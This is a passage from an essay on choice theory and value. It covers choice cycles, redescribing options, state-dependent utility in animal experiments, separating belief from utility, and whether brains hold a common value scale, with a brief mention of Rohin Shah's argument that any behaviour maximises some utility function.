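The cycle arises even though both criteria, improvement for everyone and fairness as measured by the gap, are transitive. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, show that cycles still arise in general when the first criterion is transitive and the second is an ordinary preference ranking. The arbitrator has no exchange rate between the two criteria, since she never decides how much extra benefit would make up for a given loss of fairness.

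Unlike a supply of extra rankings, this method can't explain everything. If an option wins every comparison with one other option, neither criterion can ever remove it in favour of one of them, so it must also win when all the options are available. With three options, the possibilities are:

| Explanation | Choice functions it fits, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One ranking | 6 |
| Two criteria in a fixed order | 12 |
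| Two rankings, used for different menus | 24 |

Ordered criteria fit the 6 choice functions that follow a ranking and the 6 with a cycle among the pairs. They don't fit the other 12, in which one option is chosen over each of the others in pairs but not when all three are available. The diner's choices are probably in this last group, since he takes fish over steak from the short menu and would presumably take fish over frogs' legs too. The choices of a shopper swayed by a decoy are also in this group if she prefers the cheap television to each of the others alone.

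For longer menus, Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices can be explained by a shortlist if and only if they meet two conditions. One is gamma, the condition about combining menus. The other limits when adding options can reverse a choice. If someone takes steak when the only other dish is fish, and still takes steak when a large selection of pizzas is added, then they can't take fish when only some of those pizzas are added. An observer can therefore test for a shortlist using choices alone.

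Manzini and Mariotti say cycles are common, citing an experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden in which 14% to 29% of choices were cyclical. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle among three options 25% of the time, so the frequency alone doesn't show that people use ordered criteria. Cycles that mostly ran in the direction predicted by plausible criteria would be better evidence.

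Waite's experiment with gray jays illustrates how such a prediction could work. The birds could fetch one raisin from 28 centimetres inside a tube, two from 42 or three from 56. According to Manzini and Mariotti, all the birds preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, but none preferred one to three. Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis, however, found significant violations of transitivity in only some of the birds. A jay would show this pattern if it first ruled out any tube with at least two raisins fewer than another available tube, and then chose the nearest raisins. Such a jay should take the two raisins when offered all three tubes, because the three raisins would rule out the single one, and the two are nearer than the three. A jay that took the single raisin instead would refute this account.

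### Putting the menu into the option

Defenders of a single ranking usually reply that examples like the guest's describe the options badly. In one case she can have *the last apple*, and in the other *an apple with another left in the basket*, which is a different option. If she ranks an apple with another left first, taking nothing second and the last apple third, her choices fit a single ranking.

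Bossert and Suzumura treat another of Sen's examples in a similar way. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but prefers to stay home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. "Tea" covers two outcomes, tea in a house where people use cocaine and tea in a house where they don't. The invited person can rank tea in a house without cocaine above staying home, and staying home above tea in a house with it. Before the offer of cocaine, they don't know which kind of house they would be visiting. They learn this from the offer, and their choice changes even though their ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

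Bossert and Suzumura handle norms differently. They list the options a norm forbids on each menu, and require the agent's ranking to explain only its choices among the rest. The guest can then rank an apple above nothing, but take nothing when the norm forbids the only apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when they want something enough. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango at a party, even though he would never take the last pear. If the last mango is an option he can rank, he can weigh politeness against other considerations.

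Bhattacharyya and colleagues also give a general rule for redescribing options. For each option, the theorist decides when a change of menu makes it a different option. Taking an apple from a basket of two and taking one from a basket of five might count as the same option, while taking the only apple counts as another. If a change of menu never makes a difference, this is the ordinary theory of choice. If it always does, so that the guest's options include "an apple from a basket with one apple and ten pears", no option appears on two menus. Contraction compares choices of the same option from different menus, so the guest can't violate it whatever she chooses.

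We can measure how much a redescription allows by counting the patterns of choice that fit it. Suppose a guest is offered four fruit baskets, one for each combination of one or several apples with one or several pears. She may take an apple, a pear or nothing from each, so she can respond to the four baskets in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways.

| What counts as a separate option | Patterns that fit some strict ranking |
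|---|---|
| Apple, pear, nothing | 3 |
| Last apple, other apple, last pear, other pear, nothing | 27 |
| Each fruit, or nothing, from each basket | 81 |

With the plain descriptions, she must do the same thing every time. Descriptions that separate out the last fruit of each type allow her to be polite but still rule out two-thirds of the patterns. For example, if she takes a pear from a basket with one apple and several pears, she can't take nothing from a basket with several of both. Descriptions that include the whole basket don't rule out any patterns.

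### The function that fits everything

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more general version of this objection in 2018. He was responding to the claim that a highly capable AI system must pursue goals because it would act as if it were maximising expected utility. Shah pointed out that if utilities can attach to complete histories of the world, any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. One can simply write

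*u*(*h*) = 1 if the agent does in history *h* what it actually does, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches maximizes the utility function built from its own twitching. The expected-utility conditions allow such preferences.

This function gives every possible history a number, and the numbers never change. In this sense the goat's trip to the water does imply a fixed utility scale, but so would anything else the goat could have done, which makes the function as uninformative as the one that gave every basket of shopping the same number. It doesn't help to predict the goat's next move either, because nobody can write it down without already knowing that move.

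Norms have the same weakness if an observer can invent them freely. The observer can then make any choices fit any ranking by claiming that a norm forbade every option the agent didn't take. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, so their theory constrains the guest's choices only if we can find out independently which norms she follows.

### When are two outcomes different?

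Broome proposed a rule for redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who chooses between holidays.

- Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him.
- Between Rome and staying home, he stays home, because sightseeing bores him.
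- Between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks that staying home would be cowardly.

If there are only three outcomes, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. He would say that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, and with four outcomes there is no cycle. Under Broome's rule, this defence works only if the difference gives him a rational ground for preferring one way of staying home to the other. It does if cowardice is reasonable to care about here; otherwise, Maurice is irrational.

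The rule gives plausible results for the other cases. The guest has a reason to care whether she takes the last apple, and the diner has a reason to care whether his steak is good, so each case has two outcomes. A television is just as good at home whether or not the shop stocked a worse one. The decoy therefore doesn't create a new outcome, and the shopper's choices still break contraction.

But the rule requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, and an agent's choices aren't enough to make one. Someone who thinks any preference is rational as long as it fits with the person's other preferences will not accept the rule. They could instead treat two outcomes as different whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other. That is hard to check, because Maurice can never choose between staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains.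 An observer can compare the two only indirectly, through a third option that is an alternative to each.

Broome's rule thus supports Sen's claim that consistency depends on something outside the choices. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) separates two parts of Sen's argument: that every formal consistency condition has exceptions, and that such conditions bind an agent only under some assumptions about its preferences. After re-examining Sen's puzzling choices, the paper questions the first part but finds that this strengthens the second. If the last apple is a different option, the guest's choice isn't an exception to contraction, but one has to know what she cares about to say so.

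A scientist who only wants to predict choices doesn't have to decide what is rational, but does have to test whether the new description applies to choices other than the ones that suggested it. For that test, the redescribed options must appear on more than one menu, and the theorist must say in advance which changes to a menu matter. The choice should change when the relevant feature changes and not otherwise. If the guest declines an apple because it is the last one, adding pears to the basket shouldn't change her choice, but bringing in another bowl of apples should. If the diner treats frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, a trusted friend's recommendation of the restaurant should have the same effect on the order.

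A redescription can fail this test. Suppose we say that the shopper who falls for a decoy has a stable ranking after all, because she wants "a television that is clearly better than another one in the shop". She should then want it just as much when she can see the pictures for herself as when she reads ratings of them. The experiments by Frederick, Lee and Baskin suggest that shoppers like her usually don't.

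## What if an option's worth changes with the agent's state?

Someone prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because eating dinner changed what she wanted. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to argue that conditions such as transitivity only apply while the agent's state stays the same.

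An option's worth is *state-dependent* if it changes with the condition of the agent or the world. If the goat has a utility scale at all, either the numbers on the scale change as the goat eats and drinks, or the scale covers the goat's state as well as its options.

### Separate values for food and water

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe a simple way for an animal to keep up with its own needs. It learns a separate value for each kind of reward, then adds the values up, weighted by how much it needs each kind at the moment:

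*V*(option) = *m*(food) × *V*(food) + *m*(water) × *V*(water).

Suppose a goat has learned that the left path has a food value of 4 and a water value of 1, and that the right path has a food value of 1 and a water value of 3. When the goat is hungry, its weights are 1 for food and 0.2 for water, so the left path is worth 4.2 and the right path 1.6. When it is thirsty, the weights are 0.2 for food and 1 for water, so the left path is worth 1.8 and the right path 3.2. Each time it chooses, the goat has a single value for each path and always takes the path with the higher value, but its ranking reverses once the weight on water exceeds 1.5 times the weight on food.

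The learning rule comes from a standard theory called *temporal-difference learning*. An animal keeps an estimate of the reward it can expect from each situation. When things turn out better or worse than expected, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the *prediction error*,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(this situation),

where *r* is the reward it has just received and γ is a discount for having to wait. In the standard version, *r* is the total reward. Millidge and colleagues apply the same rule separately to food, water and anything else the body needs.

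If the goat's needs never changed, both versions would end up with the same total values. They differ when a need changes suddenly. A goat that learned only total values while it was hungry would have stored 4.2 and 1.6. When it became thirsty, it would keep going left until it found out by drinking that the right path was now better. A goat with separate values would go right immediately.

### A lever that predicts salt

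Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats can change their preferences that quickly. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a pulse of salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

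Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar water. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. The rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

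Separate values can explain this behaviour if the weight on salt depends on the gap between the body's best salt level and its current one. Suppose the lever predicts 5 units of salt. A rat with slightly too much salt might have a weight of −0.4, which makes the lever worth −2. After the injections the weight might be 0.6, which makes the lever worth 3. The rat's estimate of 5 units stays the same. A fixed value for the lever can't explain the behaviour, and neither can a value that changes only through new experience of salt.

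The rats could also have remembered what followed the lever and worked out how good salt would be now. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also plan this way. But the experiment counts against the idea that the rats learned a separate value from experience for each combination of lever and bodily state, because they had never had salt while deprived of it.

Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate values in the brain. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. If animals learn a separate value for each kind of reward, some of these neurons should respond more to one kind than to another. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one suitable published dataset, which came from 19 neurons in one monkey. The monkey first made choices among three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana, which showed how much it liked each. Experimenters then recorded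 from the neurons while the monkey saw pictures that each predicted one of these rewards.

The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana. The correlation between how strongly neurons responded to the picture for one and to the picture for the other was close to zero. If every neuron signalled the same overall value, neurons that responded strongly to one picture should have responded strongly to the other. All 19 neurons responded more when the monkey liked the reward more, but in 7 of them the response also depended significantly on the kind of reward. That was more than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals about food and drink.

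Millidge and colleagues call this test preliminary because it used one monkey and few neurons. The monkey also wanted both food and drink throughout, so the data can help show whether animals learn separate values, but not whether they weight those values by need. There is other evidence, from rats, that need affects these neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally pushes dopamine activity below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it produces larger peaks than sugar does.

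### Food that a bird first met when hungry

An animal's past state can affect its choices too. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained 12 wild-caught starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. The birds learned to use one key when hungry and the other after eating. Both keys gave identical rewards, and the birds had the same number of rewarded trials with each. When they later chose between the keys, they significantly preferred the one they had learned to use when hungry.

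Pompilio and Kacelnik report in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* that starlings show this preference whether or not they are hungry when they choose, so their current hunger can't explain it. If a key's worth depended only on its payoff and the bird's present state, two keys with the same payoff would have the same worth.

Marsh and colleagues suggest that a starling values a source of food by how much good the food did it in the past. A pellet does more good to a hungry bird, so the bird places a higher value on a key that gave it food when it was hungry. This may often be a sensible rule, but it makes the value depend on the bird's earlier need as well as on the food.

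The speed of learning could also explain the result. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish later preferred a stimulus they had met when hungry, and they adjust their model so that animals learn faster about a reward when they need it more. Suppose a starling uses one key when hungry and another when not, and at first expects nothing from either. Each key gives a reward worth 1. If each reward closes 10% of the gap between the expected and actual reward when the starling is hungry and 2% when it isn't, then after ten rewards from each key, it values the key it used when hungry at 0.65 and the other at 0.18.

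Longer training could help distinguish between these explanations. If the birds learned faster when hungry, both values should eventually reach 1 and the preference should fade. If they instead remember how much each key benefited them, the preference should last.

### A decoy that changes how much a bird has eaten

Differences in state can also make an animal look inconsistent when it isn't. Researchers had reported that adding a poor third option changes how birds choose between two better ones, much like the decoy television. But Schuck-Paim and colleagues noticed that an experimenter can describe the options to a human shopper, while a bird has to learn about them by eating the food. A decoy therefore changes how much the bird has eaten.

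They trained starlings with two main options and one of two decoys. After each trial, the birds waited 60 seconds for the next.

| Option | Units of food | Delay in seconds | Food per minute, including the 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, late | 5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Small, early | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Rich decoy | 5 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Poor decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

Both decoys gave half as much food per second of delay as the main options. But because of the long wait between trials, the rich decoy supplied food four times as fast as the poor one.

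In one experiment, ten birds had no decoy but received as much free food as one or the other decoy would have provided. They preferred the large, late reward more strongly when they received less free food (*p* < 0.01). Six other birds trained with the actual decoys, and their preferences shifted in the same direction (*p* = 0.06). Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave a final group of six extra food so that the birds ate the same amount with either decoy, and the difference between the decoys disappeared (*p* = 0.68).

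Without the extra food, some of the birds also seemed to choose inconsistently. They chose the small, early reward more often from a menu of three than from a menu of two (*p* = 0.049), which no mixture of rankings can explain. But the two menus came from different parts of the experiment, in which the birds had eaten different amounts. When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared menus of two and three from the same part, they found no significant difference.

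Each group had only six birds, so the study could easily have missed a modest decoy effect. The experiment with free food is more convincing, because it changed the birds' preferences without any decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals. Barnett (2007) later studied how energy reserves affect starlings' foraging decisions and found no breaches of rationality.

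Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain the result of another of Waite's experiments with gray jays. One group of jays had repeatedly chosen between one raisin and three at the same distance, while another group had chosen between two identical single raisins. The second group later showed a stronger preference for three raisins deep inside a tube over one near the entrance. Waite attributed this to the options the jays had seen before. But the first group had collected about 62 raisins each and the second only 25, so the second group may have needed the food more.

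Suppose the contribution of food to an animal's fitness equals the square root of its reserves. Gaining 5 units instead of 2 then adds an extra √21 − √18, or 0.34, to fitness when reserves are 16, but only 0.18 when they are 64. If a starling makes fewer mistakes when the difference in fitness is larger, it will choose the larger reward more often when it has eaten less. Alternatively, well-fed birds may just be less attentive. In the free-food experiment, they also took longer to start pecking.

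### Does adding the state restore one scale?

The calculation with square roots uses a function *u*(option, state), which gives the worth of each option in each state. The function never changes, even though a pellet is worth less to a well-fed bird. A defender of fixed scales can therefore say that the goat always had a fixed scale, and that we left out its hunger and thirst.

For this to be more than a redescription that fits anything, an observer has to be able to identify the state without looking at the choice, for example by counting the hours since the goat last drank. Suppose the goat passes that test and always makes the same choices in the same state. Here are two sets of numbers that fit them:

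| State | Scale | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Both | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Thirsty | First | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Thirsty | Second | 18 | 32 |

The second scale multiplies all the thirsty values by ten, but the goat still goes left when hungry and right when thirsty. Offering it gambles wouldn't distinguish the two scales if it collects the prize in the same state in which it chooses. Adding 100 to every thirsty value would also leave its choices unchanged.

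So if we only observe choices within states, each state has its own zero and unit. Any scale of the form

*u*′(*x*, *s*) = *a*ₛ*u*(*x*, *s*) + *b*ₛ,

with every *a*ₛ greater than zero, fits as well as *u*. We can't even say whether the left path is worth more to the goat when it is hungry than the right path is when it is thirsty. On the first scale it is, by 4.2 to 3.2. On the second it isn't, by 4.2 to 32.

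The weights in the reward bases model don't determine the utility scale. Changing the thirsty weights from 0.2 for food and 1 for water to 2 and 10 gives the second scale. We can infer from the goat's choices when thirsty that water has five times the weight of food, but not how large either weight is.

Noisy choices can distinguish the two scales if we assume that the goat is equally careful in both states. Under the logistic rule, a thirsty goat would take the right path 80% of the time on the first scale and practically always on the second. But starlings that had eaten more may have paid less attention, which would have made their choices more random even if the gap in worth had stayed the same. An observer who sees only how often they choose each option can't tell whether the gap or their attention changed.

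To compare the units, we need a choice that affects the goat in both states. Suppose it is hungry now and will be thirsty tonight, and it must take the same path both times. Going right is worth 2.6 less than going left now (1.6 instead of 4.2). Tonight, going right is worth 1.4 more on the first scale or 14 more on the second. If the goat adds up worth over time, it should go left on the first scale and right on the second, so its choice rules out one of the scales.

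A gamble can then fix the ratio between the units. Suppose that taking the right path now gives the goat a 50% chance of the right path tonight and a 50% chance of the left. If it finds this as good as going left both times, its thirsty values must be *k* times those on the first scale, where 0.5 × 1.4*k* = 2.6, so *k* is about 3.7.

This method assumes that the goat gives tonight's gains the same weight as present ones. If it gave them only half the weight, *k* would have to be 7.4 to produce the same choice. The goat must also foresee that it will be thirsty and know how much it will then want water. Finally, the goat is hungry when it makes the trade, and if it would accept a different rate of exchange when thirsty, no single set of numbers would fit both choices.

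The trade doesn't fix the zero point of each state's utility scale either, because the goat will be thirsty tonight whichever path it takes. Adding 100 to all its thirsty values would raise the total for both plans by 100, so it wouldn't change the choice. Fixing the zero point requires a choice about which state to be in, such as whether to eat salty hay that will make the goat thirsty.

### The same problem with beliefs

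In economics, the state is often a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know. The score of an option is then the sum, over all the possible states, of

*p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is the utility of what the option would give in that state. Choices can reveal this product, up to a common unit and a constant for each state, but they don't reveal how to divide it into a probability and a utility.

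*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. With the insurance, she is $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If each extra dollar is always worth the same to her, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering.

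But she may value money more if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her. Several combinations of beliefs and values fit her indifference:

| Chance of recovery | Worth of a dollar if he recovers | Worth of a dollar if he doesn't | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

Because the products are the same in every row, all three combinations also predict the same choice between any other bets on his recovery. We therefore can't use such bets to distinguish someone who thinks recovery is very likely from someone who thinks it less likely but would value money more if he recovered.

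The usual solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, which selects the first row. In a letter to Aumann, Savage admitted the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Those who have examined the problem since include the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane and the economist Edi Karni. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) calls the assumption "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", even for an agent whose preferences satisfy the standard conditions.

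Choices can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If the woman seeks financial risks when her husband is well but is neutral about risk when he isn't, no single utility function for money fits both states. But having the same attitude to risk in both states wouldn't show that a dollar is worth the same to her in both.

### Separating belief from value

One remedy is to ask about imaginary choices. In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using the preferences an agent would have if each state had a specified probability. Suppose the woman says that if her husband's chances were 50%, she would be indifferent to a bet that cost her $1 if he recovered and paid her $6 if he didn't. A dollar must then be worth six times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't, which selects the last row of the table. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane instead let the agent compare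 gambles that belong to different states. Nobody can observe the choices that either method uses, so we have to trust what people say they would do.

Jay Lu's 2019 method uses real choices. The experimenter gives people information and observes how their choices change as they update their beliefs. Tsakas considers the method promising but notes that it may require a lot of data, because it depends on how often people choose each option under different information.

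Tsakas's own method uses bets about a second fact, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife doesn't know which he received. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received.

1. An experimenter offers her bets that pay only if he recovers. She is indifferent between $2 if he had the drug and $3 if he had the placebo. Assuming, as in the insurance example, that she is neutral about risk, she must think that if he recovers, there is a 60% chance that he had the drug. Both bets pay in the same state of health, so the worth of a dollar cancels out.
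2. For bets that pay only if he doesn't recover, she is indifferent between $4 if he had the drug and $1 if he had the placebo. So she must think that if he doesn't recover, there is a 20% chance that he had the drug.
3. The overall chance that he had the drug is 50%. If *q* is her probability that he recovers during the trial, then 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.5, so *q* is 75%.
4. She therefore thinks there is a 40% × 75% = 30% chance that he both had the placebo and recovers. Since half the patients receive the placebo, his chance of recovering with it is 30/50, or 60%. This is also her belief about his chances without the trial.

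Her probability is 60%, so the last row of the table is correct. As *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out, finding out what someone believes also reveals how much extra money is worth to them in one state relative to another. An extra dollar is worth six times as much to her if her husband recovers.

The method still requires an assumption about her values, that she doesn't care about the treatment once she knows the result. This would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects, but it is much more plausible than the assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers.

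Her bets still don't show how much better it would be for her if he recovered. If we added 1,000 to the utility of every outcome in which he recovers, she would choose the same bets. The amount she would pay for a treatment that improved his chances is better evidence, because that choice affects which state comes about. The economist Jacques Drèze began developing this approach in 1961. Tsakas notes that it works only for outcomes that haven't been settled yet. It could also suit animals, which can't answer questions about imaginary odds. An experimenter could let a goat learn that one kind of hay makes it thirsty, then see how much extra hay would get the goat to choose that kind.

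## Does selecting an action require a value scale inside the agent?

A goat can't walk to the hay and to the water at the same time, so something inside it has to select one. Many scientists have inferred from this that the goat's brain must represent the worth of hay and water on a single scale. This is a process claim, meaning a claim about what happens inside the goat.

Spurrett identifies three kinds of argument for an internal currency, all of them contested. One starts from the fact that an agent must use the same muscles to meet different needs, one from orderly behaviour, and one from brain recordings.

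### One set of muscles

An arm can't bend and straighten at once, but different reflexes may push it toward both. The physiologist Charles Sherrington argued in 1906 that competing reflexes converge on a *final common path*, where one reflex gains control of the muscles, rather than a mixture or sum of them, as Spurrett (2018) explains in *The Descent of Preferences*.

In 1975 David McFarland and Richard Sibly extended the idea from reflexes to whole behaviours, such as eating and drinking. If the tendencies to eat and to drink compete for control of the same body, they must converge at some point. Shizgal and Conover, who claim that orderly choice requires a single dimension of utility, cite McFarland and Sibly's paper in support.

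But tendencies can meet in several ways. Here are three that would get the goat moving:

- It goes to whichever it notices first, and ignores the other until it has finished.
- Thirst blocks eating whenever the goat's body water falls below a certain level, much as the laying sea slug's hormone blocks feeding.
- Hunger and thirst each produce a signal, the signals suppress each other, and the stronger one wins.

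Only the competition between signals compares two quantities, and even that doesn't require a cardinal scale. If hunger produces 30 impulses per second and thirst produces 40, the goat drinks, as it would if thirst produced 400. The signals can disappear once the goat starts walking, and their strength may depend on how close the water is as well as how much good it would do. The final common path therefore shows that an agent needs a point of selection, but not that it stores the worth of its options.

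Values could still help, because fixed priorities waste opportunities, as when an egg-laying slug misses the food beside it. Spurrett notes that an animal that switches between modes, such as foraging and defence, still has to decide when to switch. It also has to choose within a mode. Herring gulls, for example, prefer to brood some eggs over others depending on size, shape, colour and position.

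Adding values at the point where an agent selects an action can also require little extra machinery. In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher studied a brain region that helps direct a monkey's gaze. Before the monkey moved its eyes, the region's activity for each possible movement depended on the reward the monkey could expect from it. This activity could help the monkey choose where to look even if its brain assigned no value to anything else.

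### Sugar against electricity

Shizgal and Conover provide stronger evidence than the bottleneck does. They fitted each rat with a tube into its mouth, a drain from its stomach, and an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region where stimulation is highly rewarding. Touching one empty spout released sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and touching another triggered a train of electrical pulses. Rats don't get full on electrical stimulation, and the drain largely prevented them from getting full on sugar.

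The amount of sugar stayed the same, while the number of pulses varied between two-minute trials. One rat took the sugar almost every time when the stimulation was weak, and switched to the stimulation as the number of pulses rose. When sugar was available, it passed up trains of 34 and 38 pulses that it worked for when there was no sugar. Shizgal and Conover argue that this rules out a simple threshold, such as taking the stimulation whenever it has at least 30 pulses, because sugar would then have made no difference.

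A rat with two thresholds could still have produced these results by using the higher one whenever sugar was available. The sugar was always the same, so the rat wouldn't have needed any measure of its worth. Shizgal and Conover's next experiment makes this explanation less plausible. They paired the sugar with a train of 43 pulses, which the rat liked about as much as the sugar alone. The competing train then needed 68 pulses, instead of 48, before the rat would give up the package. To explain this with thresholds, we would need a new one for each package.

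Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*, conclude that rats can evaluate and combine the two rewards in a common system of measurement. This is good evidence of a common scale for sugar and stimulation, but the number of pulses doesn't directly measure distances on it. If every pulse were worth the same amount, matching the package should have taken about 90 pulses. Either the worth of a train rises faster than its number of pulses, or the package was worth less to the rat than the sum of its parts.

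Shizgal and Conover also tested where in the process bodily state has its effect. A rat gave up trains of stimulation for weak salt water only after a diuretic had depleted its sodium. The depletion did not seem to change the value of the stimulation itself.

In another experiment, the researchers closed the drain so that the sugar solution stayed in the rats' stomachs. The rats swallowed about 30 millilitres in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. The stimulation again kept its value, but by the end one rat no longer preferred sugar with stimulation to the same stimulation alone, and two others preferred the stimulation alone.

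These results suggest that state affects the rewards before the brain merges them into a single number. If a lack of salt acted on that number, it would make sugar more attractive along with salt. Shizgal and Conover therefore propose that hunger and salt need act while the brain still distinguishes sweet from salty, and that the electrode acts at a later stage, where only an amount remains. They cite evidence that many neurons firing slowly can be as rewarding as a few firing quickly, as expected if only the total matters. They had not yet tested whether a lack of salt leaves the value of sugar unchanged.

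On this account, the rat has an internal common scale, but salt water's value on that scale is worked out from the rat's present needs instead of being stored as a fixed value.

### Neurons that follow the worth of juice

The best-known search for such a scale in the brain is a 2006 study by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad. They recorded from neurons in the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey, and the researchers can express every offer in the same unit.

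Some neurons tracked the value of one particular juice on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they would fire about equally for one drop of grape juice and three of apple. These chosen-value neurons are the clearest candidates for a common currency, but their activity may reflect the monkey's decision rather than help produce it.

In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered two of three juices at a time, changing the pair from trial to trial. A neuron's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was available. They concluded that the neurons encode value and not just relative preference. Dino Levy and Glimcher reviewed brain-imaging studies in 2012 and argued that a nearby part of the human brain represents the worth of food, money and other rewards on one scale.

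Hayden and Niv challenged this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). They use "value" to mean an amount in a common currency that an option has regardless of the alternatives. They accept that the brain can calculate such amounts but doubt that it does so by default.

Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better offers, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. But better offers also attract attention and prompt more vigorous movement, so neurons that signal attention or movement would appear to track value too. When an experiment uses only a few juices, neurons that merely identify the juice could also appear to track value by chance.

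Stimulating neurons can help separate causes from correlations. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex made monkeys choose as if an offered juice had become more valuable, while strong stimulation made their choices more variable. This is good evidence that activity there affects choice, but weaker evidence that the activity represents value, because increasing a monkey's attention to a juice might have a similar effect.

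Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If two pictures each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice, showing them together should produce roughly the same response in value neurons as a third picture that signals 0.2 millilitres. Neurons that identify pictures wouldn't be expected to respond this way. To Hayden and Niv's knowledge, nobody had run the test. Shizgal and Conover's rats passed a similar test in their behaviour, since adding stimulation to sugar made the combination worth more to them, but their choices don't show which neurons combined the values.

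Hayden and Niv think there may be a deeper obstacle to finding value in the brain. Researchers infer value from choices, so a neuron that tracked value perfectly would also track preference perfectly. To tell the two apart, researchers need a case where preference changes but value doesn't. For example, drawing people's attention to an item can make them choose it more often, and also changes activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Hayden and Niv think such methods shouldn't change an item's economic worth. A defender of value neurons could reply that the item has become worth more to the person, and no evidence independent of the person's choices settles who is right.

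### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

If the orbitofrontal cortex doesn't represent values, the brain must choose in some other way. Hayden and Niv favour *policy learning*, in which an agent learns how strongly to favour each action without estimating what the action is worth. In the *actor–critic* method, a "critic" learns how much reward to expect from the situation as a whole. An "actor" then strengthens its tendency to take an action if the result is better than expected, and weakens it if the result is worse.

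Suppose four levers give a rat 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it presses them at random, it expects 2.25 drops, so the prediction errors are −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. It starts pressing the last two levers more often, and its expectation rises towards 3. Small differences between those two levers can then grow until the rat presses only one of them. Hayden and Niv say that its final weights for the four levers might be 0, 0, 1 and 0.

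The rat's choices now fit a utility scale perfectly, but its weights don't encode that the second lever gives more than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. An experimenter could test for this by jamming the third lever. A rat that had stored the value of each lever would switch to the fourth immediately, while a rat with only these weights would have to explore.

Hayden and Niv describe a study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw whose results fit policy learning. Participants chose between two options and saw both outcomes each time. Their behaviour and brain signals suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as if learning how much to favour one over the other.

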